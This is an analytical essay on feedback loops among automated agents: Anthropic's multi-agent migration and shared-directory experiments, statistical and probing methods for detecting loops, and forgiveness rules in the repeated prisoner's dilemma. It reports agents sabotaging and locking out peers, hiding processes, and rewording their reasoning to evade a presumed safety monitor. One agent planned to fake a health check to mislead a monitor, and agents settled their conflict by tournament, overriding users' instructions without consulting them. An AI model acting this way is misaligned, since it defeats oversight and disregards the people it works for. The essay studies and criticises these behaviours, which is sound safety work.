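Another Anthropic experiment gives further reason for caution about the newer models' progress. Teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game. In the largest teams, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because they rarely edited each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and had a high rate of accepted changes. In the migration experiment, agents could not avoid conflict by staying apart, because all three had to replace the same program.

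### Mistaking a colleague for a saboteur

The agents first interpreted the interference as sabotage, but they were wrong and had only weak evidence for it. Suppose an agent finds that its Rust version has disappeared and a Go version is running instead. A saboteur could have caused this, but so could a colleague with instructions to migrate the program to Go. If the agent already thought a colleague was ten times as likely as a saboteur, the missing program alone gives it no reason to change those odds.

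The Go version is better evidence because an agent assigned to migrate the program would have to write a complete working version in another language, and a saboteur would have little reason to. An agent that examined the Go version could have guessed the other agent's instructions.

Retaliation makes it harder for an agent to correct a mistaken belief that its rivals are sabotaging it. When the agent shuts down their programs or locks them out, they have good reason to see an attack. If they respond in kind, the agent finds real sabotage, which seems to confirm its original belief. The agents' beliefs about each other then help sustain the loop, along with their conflict over the shared machine. To escape it, an agent has to check the order of events in its own log and consider whether the latest attack was a response to something it did.

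In the episodes that ended well, agents concluded that the interference came from conflicting instructions. They removed their malicious code, apologized, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that "my peers have behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, the agents had no ready-made way to talk to each other. They ended their conflict by leaving explanations on the shared machine, in text files and in the notes attached to code changes.

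Anthropic's account suggests that the new interpretation led to the truce, but the experiment didn't vary what the agents knew. Researchers could test the link by putting a file with all three instructions on the shared machine at the start. If the fighting stopped, the agents had mainly lacked information, but if they read the file and fought anyway, they had been unwilling to stop.

### A shared directory by accident

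A similar conflict had already happened by accident. Anthropic described it two months before publishing the experiment, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks. Several Mythos 5 agents were solving math problems, and a fault in the software that launched them sometimes started them in the same directory, so they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call a service.

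Many of these agents shut down other agents' processes and tried to protect their own, partly by hiding them. Some wrote background programs to remove duplicate processes, which suggests they may have mistaken other agents' processes for stray copies of their own. If so, the agents that lost work had no way to know that the shutdowns were meant as cleanup rather than attacks.

The agents' instructions were compatible, since one agent can solve a math problem without preventing another from doing so. They interfered with each other only because they shared resources. Separate directories would have prevented most of the interference, although the agents might still have competed for the limited number of calls.

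Some of these agents also made the opposite mistake from the migration agents by blaming an automatic safeguard for what other agents were doing. They thought it was scanning their reasoning for certain words and ending their processes, so they changed their vocabulary to avoid it. This is worrying even apart from the question of loops, because they were trying to get around what they believed was a safety control.

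A process that stops unexpectedly is poor evidence of a rival agent. It may have crashed, run out of memory or reached a time limit. The agent may also have stopped it itself. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the system card, mentions a session in which Mythos 5 accidentally shut down its own command line. Unfamiliar files that keep changing would be better evidence that another agent is using the directory.

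Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare. Its automated monitoring covers most internal use of the model and found this one case, which involved many agents. But most jobs never put two agents in the same directory, so a low rate across all jobs doesn't mean conflicts are rare among agents that share one.

The monitoring may also miss cases, so the one observed case is a minimum count. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questions how much Anthropic would notice, because the company found unintended internet access in one of its own evaluations only through a large retrospective review.

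Milder interference also occurs in ordinary work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* describes a session in which Mythos 5, while preparing a code change for an engineer, overwrote work that a parallel Claude session had saved to the same branch. A single overwrite like this could start a loop if the other agent restored its work and treated the loss as deliberate.

### Noticing a loop and choosing to leave it

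An agent can notice another agent but miss the loop between them, or notice the loop but not choose to stop. The migration agents soon realized that someone else was active on the shared machine, which at first made matters worse because it gave them a target. Some of the math agents did not realize this and blamed a safeguard instead.

To notice the loop, an agent must also see that its own actions are provoking the other side. One Mythos Preview agent seems to have understood this, but it still considered removing the others' access. It recognized that doing so could harm "real colleagues" and weighed that harm against an "infinite deploy war" that would make the shared program unusable.

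A lockout does end the loop, and it might do less damage to the program than an endless fight. But the agent had left out a third option, which was to stop installing its own version and ask the users what they wanted.

An agent may take an action even when it knows the action is wrong. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. In some of these cases, measurements of its internal activity indicate that it registers the action as a transgression while carrying it out. Better loop detection would therefore not be enough to stop a model that continues despite recognizing the loop.

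Anthropic suggests two explanations for why some models stop and others don't. One is whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this, and they behaved worst in the experiment.

The other explanation is that companies want agents to overcome obstacles without asking for help every time, since an agent that stops at each error message is of little use. The same persistence becomes harmful if the obstacle is another agent doing its job. Developers want the agent to stop in that case, but at first both kinds of obstacle may look like a program that has failed to run.

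The remedy depends on which of these problems the agent has. A list of everyone using the machine would help an agent that doesn't know about the others. An agent that misses the loop needs a record of who changed what and in which order. An agent that understands the situation and continues would need a firm limit on its actions or different training, because neither the list nor the record would help it much.

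Agents also do not reliably ask for a person. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is no evidence that any agent in one misbehaving swarm tried to report or stop the group. It suggests that the agents' influence on one another helped them justify what they were already doing.

The migration agents had misbehaved too, yet some of them admitted it. One possible reason is that they were blocking each other, so each had something to gain from ending the conflict. When agents in a loop help each other toward a bad result, as pricing programs do when they match each other's high prices, none of them has that incentive.

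### Settling the matter by tournament

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a tournament. They compared how well the program performed in each language, and the losers let the winner take over the code.

The agent working on Rust had looked for an objective test that all three agents could verify. It expected Rust to win and described the proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measurements that favored it. In that episode Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the tasks their users had assigned.

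A truce can therefore end the loop without giving the users any say in the result. The table compares the possible endings from the users' point of view.

| Ending | Version that remains | Who made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unsettled | Whichever an agent installed last | Nobody |
| Force | That of the agent that locked out the others | That agent |
| Passivity | That of the agent that kept going | The two that gave up |
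| Tournament | The one that performed best | The three agents |
| Standing down and asking | Whichever the users prefer | The users |

The tournament was arguably reasonable. At least two of the three instructions had to fail, so the losing agents did not give up an outcome that would have satisfied all three users. A test that everyone accepts is also less destructive than a lockout and produces useful information about the three versions.

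The weakness is that the users may have wanted a particular language for reasons other than performance. Suppose the Rust version answers a request in 2 milliseconds and the Go version in 3. If the company's engineers all know Go and none of them knows Rust, saving one millisecond is a poor reason to give them a program they can't maintain. The agents could not have learned this from a benchmark and would have had to ask the users.

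*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because the agents agreed to set aside two of the three users' instructions without involving those users. It adds that stronger models may get better at communicating and coordinating without getting better at preserving what the user wanted. On this view, smooth cooperation can make the problem harder to spot, since there is no conflict to draw a person's attention to it.

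That seems right for a decision as large as the language of a shared program. Agents can reasonably settle small matters themselves, such as whose job runs first, because users would rarely want to be interrupted for them. But a user who asked for Go and got Rust has received something substantially different from what they requested. The agent should have treated its instruction as blocked and told the user before abandoning it.

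The agents could have held the tournament without acting on its outcome and still kept most of its benefits. They could have restored the original Python program, saved the three new versions separately and sent the users the measurements. This would have caused a delay, possibly of many hours if the conflict began at night, but waiting would usually have been acceptable because the original program already worked.

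Anthropic counts any resolution that all three agents accept, including a tournament, as a truce. The 98 percent figure therefore measures how often the agents agreed with each other, not how often they returned the decision to a person.

### Objections to the setup

Anthropic deliberately created the conflict and gave the agents the power to shut each other out. *The Agents Called a Truce* notes that these conditions rarely occur together in normal use and describes the experiment as closer to a stress test.

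The shared-directory case is a partial answer to this objection, because nobody planned that conflict and the agents' tasks were compatible. Agents also don't always need administrator rights to interfere with each other, since programs running under the same user account can normally shut one another down. But the case also began with an unusual fault, so it is evidence that conflicts can arise by accident, not that they are common.

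Broad permissions probably explain how severe the migration conflict became, but not why it existed. Without administrator rights, the agents could not have removed each other's access. But they would still have needed permission to replace the program, which is enough to allow a livelock in which they reinstall it endlessly. Repeating the experiment with narrower permissions would show how much of the sabotage remained.

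The commentary recommends that developers give ordinary agents no administrator rights and make the system able to halt them and call a person when they repeatedly overwrite each other. It also recommends that someone other than the agents check whether the result is what the user requested.

A coordinator with real authority could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before the work began. In the game-building experiment, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes the result to the executive having no real power, such as the ability to cancel another agent's work.

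Another objection is that the three agents were always copies of one model, which could have made truces easier. An agent can start to predict how a copy of itself will react by considering what it would do in the same position, and a compromise that appeals to one copy will probably appeal to the others. Agents from different companies might distrust each other's apologies or prefer different solutions.

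Similarity between agents can also hinder cooperation. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does. The agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Using copies of the same model in the migration experiment could therefore have helped or hindered cooperation, and only episodes with a mixture of models would show which.

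Mythos 5 may also have suspected it was being tested, and an agent that thinks researchers are watching might be quicker to apologize. Anthropic reports that the model is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider this possibility. Its behavior did not change dramatically when Anthropic reduced this suspicion in other tests, which is somewhat reassuring, but those tests did not involve three agents competing for one machine.

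The migration experiment gives some information about how a conflict develops once the conditions for it exist, but it also can't show how often those conditions, or the resulting fights, occur in practice. Suppose one job in 10,000 puts agents with conflicting instructions on a machine where they can shut each other out, and half of those cases turn into a fight. A company that runs a million jobs a day would then have about 50 fights daily. If only one job in ten million did this, the company would have one fight every 20 days.

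## Which signals reveal a loop

An agent in a loop usually has evidence of it in its own log before anyone stops the loop. The table lists the earliest signal available in ten of the cases described so far.

| Case | Form of loop | Earliest signal available to the agent | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booksellers, 2011 | Growth | Same growth ratio at every update | A biologist, later probably a seller | A price cut by one seller |
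| Overture bidders, 2002–03 | Repeated climb and drop | Rival always one cent higher | Economists | Nothing lasting; each climb ended at a bidder's maximum |
| Ethereum bots, 2018 | Growth | Replies within 55 milliseconds, regular raises | Researchers, afterwards | The next block |
| Amazon's server manager, 2025 | Livelock | Many attempts, few completed leases | Engineers | Limits on new work, restarts |
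| Internet, 1986 | Lasting overload | Lost packets | Network researchers | A rule that slows senders after losses |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Cascade | Far fewer buy orders than contracts left to sell | The exchange's automatic check | A five-second pause |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot, 2010–12 | Livelock | The same correction after every restoration | A Wikipedia user | A developer's fix |
| Ash and Flux, 2026 | Endless exchange | Many replies, no progress for the owner | The owner or the agents (accounts differ) | The owner or the agents |
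| Migration agents, 2026 | Escalating conflict | A working version in another language | Some of the agents | Truce, lockout, withdrawal or the time limit |
| German petrol stations | Quiet settling | Margins above their earlier level | Economists | No recorded end |

In seven of these cases, people noticed the loop before any program detected it. Most of the programs followed fixed rules and had no check for loops, so they did not respond to the signals in their logs. Only some of the migration agents, and perhaps Ash and Flux, recognized that they were in a loop and ended it themselves.

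*Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was back up to $237.19 on April 23, four days after the booksellers cut it. The old multipliers would have raised it from $134.97 to about $217 after two cycles and $275 after three, so one of the sellers had probably changed its rule or set a price by hand. Adweek reported after the drop that profnath no longer had the book in stock, so bordeebook had no profnath price to follow and could not continue the loop.

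Which tests an agent can use depends on the number of parties and whether the agent can see its rival. If there are two parties, either can pause and watch what the other does, but one internet sender among thousands learns little by pausing. The booksellers could read each other's prices, while the two programs in the 5G experiment could only have tested whether their shared capacity responded to their actions.

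A loop's speed determines how much evidence an agent can collect before the harm is done. The Ethereum bots made more than 80 bids in 14 seconds, while FrescoBot ran every month or two, so Mathbot would have had about six to twelve observations a year. A loop that settles quietly is harder to detect at any speed, because the log contains little change. The petrol stations would have needed to compare their margins with those from before they adopted the software.

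### Tests that only require watching

The simplest passive test is to check for a constant growth ratio, like the one in the booksellers' logs, but a supplier's regular cost increases can cause a false positive. The branching ratio, a related measure used for trading cascades, counts events, and changing news can cause a false positive there too.

Lagged correlation measures how closely changes in one series match later changes in another. If a competitor's price moves two hours after the agent's, day after day, the competitor may be responding to the agent. But a common cause that reaches the agent first produces the same pattern, as when a wholesaler sends its new price list to one shop on Monday and another on Tuesday.

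The agent also has to know which delay to look for. In *Elasticity Detection* (2018), Goyal, Narayan and colleagues used lagged correlation to test whether other internet traffic was reacting to a sender. The method worked well only if much of that traffic was reactive and had about the same round-trip time as the sender. It was impractical when several competing senders had different delays, because no single lag lined up all their responses.

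Granger causality tests whether one series helps predict another. The agent makes two forecasts of its rival's next price, one from the rival's past prices alone and one that adds the agent's own past prices. Suppose the average squared error over 100 rounds falls from 1.0 to 0.8 when the agent adds one past price of its own. An irrelevant series would reduce the error by only about 1 percent on average, so this is good evidence that the agent's past prices help predict the rival's. Unlike lagged correlation, the test rules out the possibility that the rival is just continuing its own trend. A common cause can still produce a false positive unless the agent has measured it and included it in both forecasts.

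Transfer entropy makes the same comparison without assuming that responses are proportional. It measures, in bits, how much the agent's past reduces uncertainty about the rival's next move once the rival's past is known. Suppose a rival raises its price after the agent changes its price in either direction, and lowers it otherwise. If the agent's increases and cuts are equally common, the correlation between the agent's price changes and the rival's is zero. If the agent also changes its price at random half the time, transfer entropy is one bit, because the agent's last move determines the rival's next one.

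This flexibility requires much more data. If the agent sorts prices into ten levels, it must estimate how often each of 1,000 combinations of its own last price, the rival's last price and the rival's next price occurs. Transfer entropy is also no better than Granger causality at ruling out a common cause that the agent hasn't measured.

Convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology, works backward from effect to cause. If the agent affects its rival, the rival's history should contain traces of the agent's actions. The method takes a short stretch of the rival's prices, finds similar stretches elsewhere in the record, and averages the agent's actions at those times. If these averages match the agent's real actions, and the match improves as the record gets longer, that counts as evidence that the agent influences the rival.

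Convergent cross mapping suits systems that keep returning to similar states, such as Overture's sawtooth bidding. It can detect influence in some systems where Granger causality fails because each series already contains most of the information in the other. But a strong common cause can make two series move together so closely that each can be estimated from the other, even if neither affects the other.

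### How the agent's own rule hides the answer

All five tests have trouble when the agent follows its own rule exactly. Profnath always charged 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, so its prices added no information to bordeebook's. The table shows what the tests would have found in profnath's log if bordeebook had been following profnath, and if it had instead been raising its price by 26.8 percent a day regardless of profnath's price.

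| Test | Bordeebook follows profnath | Bordeebook ignores profnath |
|---|---|---|
| Growth ratio | 1.268 | 1.268 |
| Lagged correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Granger causality | No improvement in the forecast | No improvement in the forecast |
| Transfer entropy | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Convergent cross mapping | No usable result, since prices never return to an earlier level | The same |

Control engineers have studied this problem for decades, because they often have to work out how a machine responds while a controller is running it, a task they call closed-loop identification. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) explains that the task is difficult because the loop carries unmeasurable disturbances into both the input and the output, which makes the two correlated.

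A little algebra shows what profnath could not learn. Suppose bordeebook's next price is c times its own last price plus b times profnath's price. Here c is any trend of bordeebook's own and b is its response to profnath. Since profnath charges 0.9983 times bordeebook's last price, bordeebook's price grows each day by a factor of

c + 0.9983b

Profnath can learn from its log only that this sum is 1.268. That value fits a seller that only follows profnath (c = 0, b = 1.2706), a seller that ignores profnath (c = 1.268, b = 0), and any mixture of the two. Pelckmans (2010) derives the same ambiguity for a system with random noise in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, so a longer log would not have settled the question.

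*Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) points out that an agent can't remove this ambiguity by knowing its own rule, but can remove it by switching between two rules. Suppose profnath had started to charge 0.90 times bordeebook's price. The daily growth in bordeebook's price would have fallen from 26.8 percent to 14.4 percent if bordeebook was following profnath, and stayed at 26.8 percent if it was ignoring profnath. The growth factors under the two rules give two equations with only one solution for b and c.

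Ordinary correlation can also give a wrong answer that looks certain. Gustavsson and colleagues show that when a fixed rule is the only link from a system's output back to its input, correlation methods return the inverse of that rule. If an agent always sets its own value x to 0.8 times its rival's value y, then y is always 1.25 times x. An agent that read this as its rival's response would report a strength of 1.25 even if the rival ignored it completely.

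### Pausing

The simplest change of rule is a pause, in which the agent keeps its own output fixed and watches whether the other system's output keeps changing. When both programs follow exact rules, one skipped update can be enough to reveal the loop, as it would have been for profnath. With noisy data, the agent has to pause many times and compare those rounds with ordinary ones.

The agent should choose at random which rounds to pause. If it paused only at night, it might mistake the usual overnight drop in activity for a response to the pause. Random timing ensures that no common cause determines both the pauses and the change in activity, which no passive test can do.

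A pause also reduces the loop gain to zero while it lasts, so it limits the damage even if the agent learns nothing from it. But other systems may treat the silence as a failure, as the gaming platform's manager program did, or send their requests again. An agent can avoid some of these problems by sending a short message saying it is still running.

### Small random probes

A random probe lets the agent test for a loop while it keeps working. In each round, the agent randomly raises or lowers its output by a small fixed amount. It then compares the other system's actions after increases with those after decreases. If they differ consistently, something is responding to the agent, because the random choices are unrelated to outside events.

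The number of rounds required depends on the other side's response b, the probe size s and the noise. Noise here means the variation in the other side's actions that remains after the agent has allowed for its previous action and for the probe. If the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent from round to round, the standard error of the estimate of b after n rounds is

σ / (s√n)

For the estimate to be three standard errors from zero, the agent needs

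n = (3σ / bs)²

With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, this comes to 36 divided by s².

| Probe size | Rounds needed | Time at one round a day | Time at ten rounds a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 900 | 2.5 years | 90 seconds |
| 0.5 | 144 | 144 days | 14 seconds |
| 1 | 36 | 36 days | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 9 | 9 days | 1 second |

Reducing the probe to a fifth of its size multiplies the number of rounds by 25. Small probes are therefore practical for a program that acts many times a second, but not for a bookseller that updates once a day.

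These are minimum figures. The estimate varies from one test to the next, so with 36 probes of size 1 it would fall short of three standard errors about half the time. The agent would need about 87 probes of that size to detect the response 95 percent of the time.

The agent also has to compare the other side's actions with its own random changes alone. Suppose it records one pair of values a day, but both sides react to each other within the day. Its own rule has strength 0.8, the other side's real response is 0.5, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The equations in Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* imply that fitting a line to all the agent's actions would give an estimated response of 1.21 with random changes of size 0.2, and 0.79 with random changes of size 1. The agent can get the correct value, 0.5, by measuring how much each side moves with the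 random changes and dividing the other side's movement by its own.

### From a response to the loop gain

An agent that knows the strength of its own rule, a, can now calculate the loop gain by multiplying a by its measured value of b. If a is 0.8 and the measured b is 0.5, the gain is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. After 36 probes of size 1, the standard error is about 0.17 for b and about 0.13 for the gain. The 95 percent range for the gain is 0.14 to 0.66, which is below 1, so disturbances should die out.

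If the agent's rule has strength 1.8, the same measurement gives a gain of 0.9, with a range of about 0.3 to 1.5. The agent has good evidence of a response but can't tell whether disturbances will grow, because the range extends above and below 1. It would need 2,916 rounds instead of 36 to put a gain of 0.9 three standard errors below 1.

Sometimes the agent can measure only the total effect after a change has gone around the loop many times. If it permanently raises its output by 1 and the other side eventually rises by T, then

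b = T / (1 + aT)

With a = 1.8 and a total rise of 5, b is 5 / (1 + 9) = 0.5, and the loop gain is again 0.9. Enqvist calls this the indirect approach. It works only if the loop settles, and Enqvist warns that any error in describing the agent's own rule, including forgetting an upper limit, reduces accuracy.

Random noise is a good probe when the agent knows little about the other system. In *On the identification of a feedback controlled system*, Gevers (1975) found that methods using random noise need the least information about how the system works. But *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) shows that an outside signal fully removes the bias from feedback only in linear systems, where responses are proportional to their causes. In other systems, the indirect method still leaves a smaller error.

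Many of the programs in these cases do not respond linearly. A seller that ignores price changes below 1 percent would not react to a probe of half a percent, and a seller at its minimum price would not react to a cut of any size. An agent that sees no response to its probe could wrongly conclude that the other program never responds.

### A working probe on the internet

Goyal and colleagues built Nimbus, a system that probes other traffic on a shared internet link. They built it because a sender that slows down as soon as delays rise gets very little capacity when it competes with senders that speed up until packets are lost. Such a sender can slow down early without losing its share only if the other traffic doesn't expand to take the capacity it gives up.

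Nimbus sends slightly faster and then slightly slower than its normal rate, five times a second, while keeping the average the same. It works out the rate of the other traffic from how much its own data slows down on the way. Suppose it sends 40 megabits a second into a busy 96-megabit link and only 32 arrive. Its data makes up a third of what leaves the link, so its 40 megabits must also be a third of what enters. The total coming in is therefore 120 megabits a second, of which the others are sending 80.

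Nimbus then checks whether the other traffic also rises and falls five times a second. This avoids the problem with lagged correlation, because all senders that react to the pulses do so at the same frequency, whatever their delay. Nimbus divides the strength of the five-per-second rhythm over the last five seconds by that of nearby frequencies, and counts a ratio of at least 2 as a reaction. The median ratio was about 1 when none of the traffic reacted and 10 when all of it did. Nimbus was right at least 85 percent of the time across a wide range of mixed traffic.

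The probe missed senders that reacted too slowly. Longer pulses detected one type of slow sender, but they put more data into the queue and could cause congestion. An agent that finds no response has therefore ruled out only responses fast enough for its probe to detect.

Several agents that probe at once can also mislead each other. If every Nimbus sender pulsed at the same frequency, each would detect the others' pulses, treat them as a sign of aggressive traffic, and compete harder, even with no aggressive sender on the link. Goyal and colleagues solved this by having one sender pulse while the rest watch. The senders choose the pulser at random without exchanging messages, and the watchers smooth their rates so that they don't appear to respond to the pulses.

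Nimbus competes harder when it detects a response, which is sensible when the goal is a fair share of a link. In a bidding war, the same reaction would make the loop worse. An agent that detects a response therefore still has to decide what to do about it.

### What probing costs and gives away

Using smaller probes can do more harm in total. If each probe does harm in proportion to its size, 900 probes of size 0.2 do 180 units of harm, while 36 probes of size 1 do 36. If the harm grows with the square of the size, both tests do 36 units of harm, but the test with larger probes finishes 25 times as fast.

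Large probes carry other risks. In the Ethereum model, a bot that raises too early or by too much sets off retaliation that wipes out the profit. The loop can also amplify the probe. At a gain of 0.9, a lasting change eventually becomes ten times as large, so an agent should start with brief changes that average out to zero.

A probe can also reveal the agent's own behavior. A rival that notices regular price changes could learn that it faces a program and how that program reacts to a reply. It could then ignore small changes to hide its response, or follow price increases to encourage more of them. Random probes are harder to predict than regular ones, but the rival can still see the prices. A seller may also probe with bad intentions. The FTC alleges that Amazon tested whether other retailers followed its prices and then used what it learned to raise prices.

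In a hostile exchange, the other system may fake the signals an agent checks. In Anthropic's migration experiment, one Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program report "typescript" in its health check, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would misidentify the Rust program as that agent's own. A check that relied on that report would have found nothing wrong, so examining the running program itself would have been more reliable.

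### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if runaway loops are rare. Suppose 1 exchange in 1,000 is a runaway loop, and a detector catches 95 percent of these loops but also flags 1 percent of ordinary exchanges. Among 100,000 exchanges, it catches 95 of the 100 runaway loops and raises 999 false alarms. So 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, are correct.

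| Frequency of runaway loops | Loops caught per 100,000 exchanges | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1% |

Nobody has measured how common runaway loops are among automated systems, so we don't know which row of the table applies. In the Wikipedia replication, about 90 percent of quick, repeated reversals were routine work, which suggests that false alarms are also a problem in practice.

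A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Running another detector of the same accuracy on the 1,094 alarms would leave about 90 real loops and 10 false alarms. But two passive tests may both mistake the same common cause for a loop, and then the second adds little. A pause or a probe is a better follow-up to a passive test, because random changes rule out a common cause, which is the explanation passive tests handle worst.

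The right response to a single alarm depends on how much a false alarm costs compared with how much ending a real loop saves. Suppose 95 alarms are real, 999 are false, and ending a real loop saves $100. If the agent slows down at every alarm, and each false alarm costs $1, it saves $9,500 and loses $999. If it cancels the exchange instead, and each false alarm costs $50, it saves the same $9,500 but loses $49,950. At these rates, a response is worthwhile only if ending a real loop saves more than about 10.5 times what a false alarm costs.

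Weak evidence should trigger small, reversible responses, such as waiting longer or holding a price steady. If the other system's behavior then changes, the agent has better evidence for its next decision. It can reserve disruptive steps, such as ending a contract or shutting down a service, for cases where several kinds of evidence agree. But if a loop can do great damage in seconds, the agent may have no time for a second test, so a firm limit is safer, even if it sometimes stops useful work.

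### Whether the agent or the platform should look

The best argument for leaving detection to the platform (the marketplace, exchange or network that the agents share) is that the platform has data from both sides. Amazon had both booksellers' prices and the time of every change. CME knew which accounts were passing contracts to one another, while the selling program had only the total volume. A platform can also attach counters and identifiers that mark returning messages, and these marks are much stronger evidence of a loop than a correlation is.

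*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even if every agent in it is safe, and lists conversational loops among the failures that arise between agents. Inspecting each agent separately may never reveal a fault in their interaction. In Google's example, where one click led to 64 database attempts, each layer's own log looked reasonable.

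Agents could pool their evidence instead, but they may do it badly. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, in areas such as hiring and investment. The facts that all four agents had favored the wrong option, while the facts that favored the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. None of these tasks involved a feedback loop, but the result suggests that one observer with the complete record would do better than several agents pooling partial records.

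The platform may also be the only party that can stop a loop among many agents, since one client among thousands can't restart the system or cut off communication. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite repeated reports of overloads that ended only after drastic measures like these.

The best argument for having the agent detect the loop is that it can run experiments and has information about its goals. It can pause, change its rule or add a random probe, while a platform that only watches has to rely on passive tests. The agent also has access to its costs and its owner's request, so it can tell a planned discount from a price war and useful repetition from a livelock. A platform's operator would have to ask for this information or guess.

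The agent can also act where no platform is in charge. In a 2026 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where one organization governs every agent, settings where several organizations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Any single organization has less control in each successive setting. On the open internet, an agent may deal with a stranger through services that neither of them runs, so nobody has the complete record.

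The cases support both arguments. Internet senders infer congestion from their own lost packets, and a vacation program needs only a list of the people it has answered. These local rules work without a diagnosis from the network. But the migration agents noticed each other and still escalated, and the selling program in 2010 kept selling after a five-second pause in E-mini trading had steadied the price. Platforms also miss loops or leave them alone. The booksellers' prices were on Amazon's own site, yet Eisen's account mentions no action by Amazon.

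False alarms are a bigger problem for platforms because they handle so many exchanges. With the detector in the example, a platform that handles a million exchanges a day would catch 950 runaway loops and raise 9,990 false alarms. If it suspended every suspected pair, it would interrupt far more useful exchanges than runaway loops. It could instead send each agent a warning with the relevant part of the record, and the agent could run a probe or check its progress. The platform would still need firm limits for agents that ignored the warning.

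This division of work makes sense for loops that harm the agents' owners. It is less likely to work for matched high prices, because the sellers profit from them. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may profit too. In the petrol station case, economists found the high margins by comparing stations before and after they adopted pricing software. A competition regulator could make the same comparison and, unlike the sellers, would have a reason to act on the result.

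## Training and testing de-escalation in simulation

An agent that detects a loop still has to respond in a way that ends it. Researchers have long simulated this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously in each round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

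A rule called tit-for-tat became famous after it won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which he described in 1984. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that nobody can exploit the rule for long, because it answers defection with defection until the other player cooperates again. But suppose players A and B both follow the rule, and B defects by mistake in round 2.

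| Round | A | B | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

The retaliation continues until one player makes another mistake. Each defection leads to exactly one more, so the loop gain is 1 and the disturbance neither grows nor dies out. The players now average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If the player who is about to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player who is about to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting and each get 1 point a round. Over a long game with occasional random mistakes, the players average 2.25 points a round.

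### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat ignores a defection with probability g and retaliates otherwise. Each defection triggers 1 − g more on average, so one mistake leads to an average of 1/g defections, including the mistake itself. The same formula gave the average size of a trading cascade, with 1 − g as the branching ratio.

A high g ends the retaliation quickly but lets a player gain by defecting deliberately. Suppose a player defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 points by defecting, because it gets 5 instead of 3. The generous player retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − g, in which case the defector loses 3 points. On average, the defector gains if 3(1 − g) is less than 2, which means g is above one third.

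Constant defection is also a danger. It earns an average of 5g + (1 − g) points a round, which is more than the 3 points for cooperating if g is above one half. The most generous safe value is the smaller of these two limits:

g = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)]

Here T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for both cooperating, P for both defecting, and S for cooperating alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are one third and one half, so g is one third.

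| Chance of forgiving (g) | Defections caused by one mistake | Gain from one deliberate defection | Constant defector's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | No limit | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

The safe amount of forgiveness depends on the payoffs. If defecting alone earned 5.7 points instead of 5, the limit would fall from one third to one tenth. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion for a version in which players take turns. Forgiveness is essential in that version when players make mistakes, but others can exploit it if cooperation isn't valuable enough. It also fails in a population dominated by exploiters.

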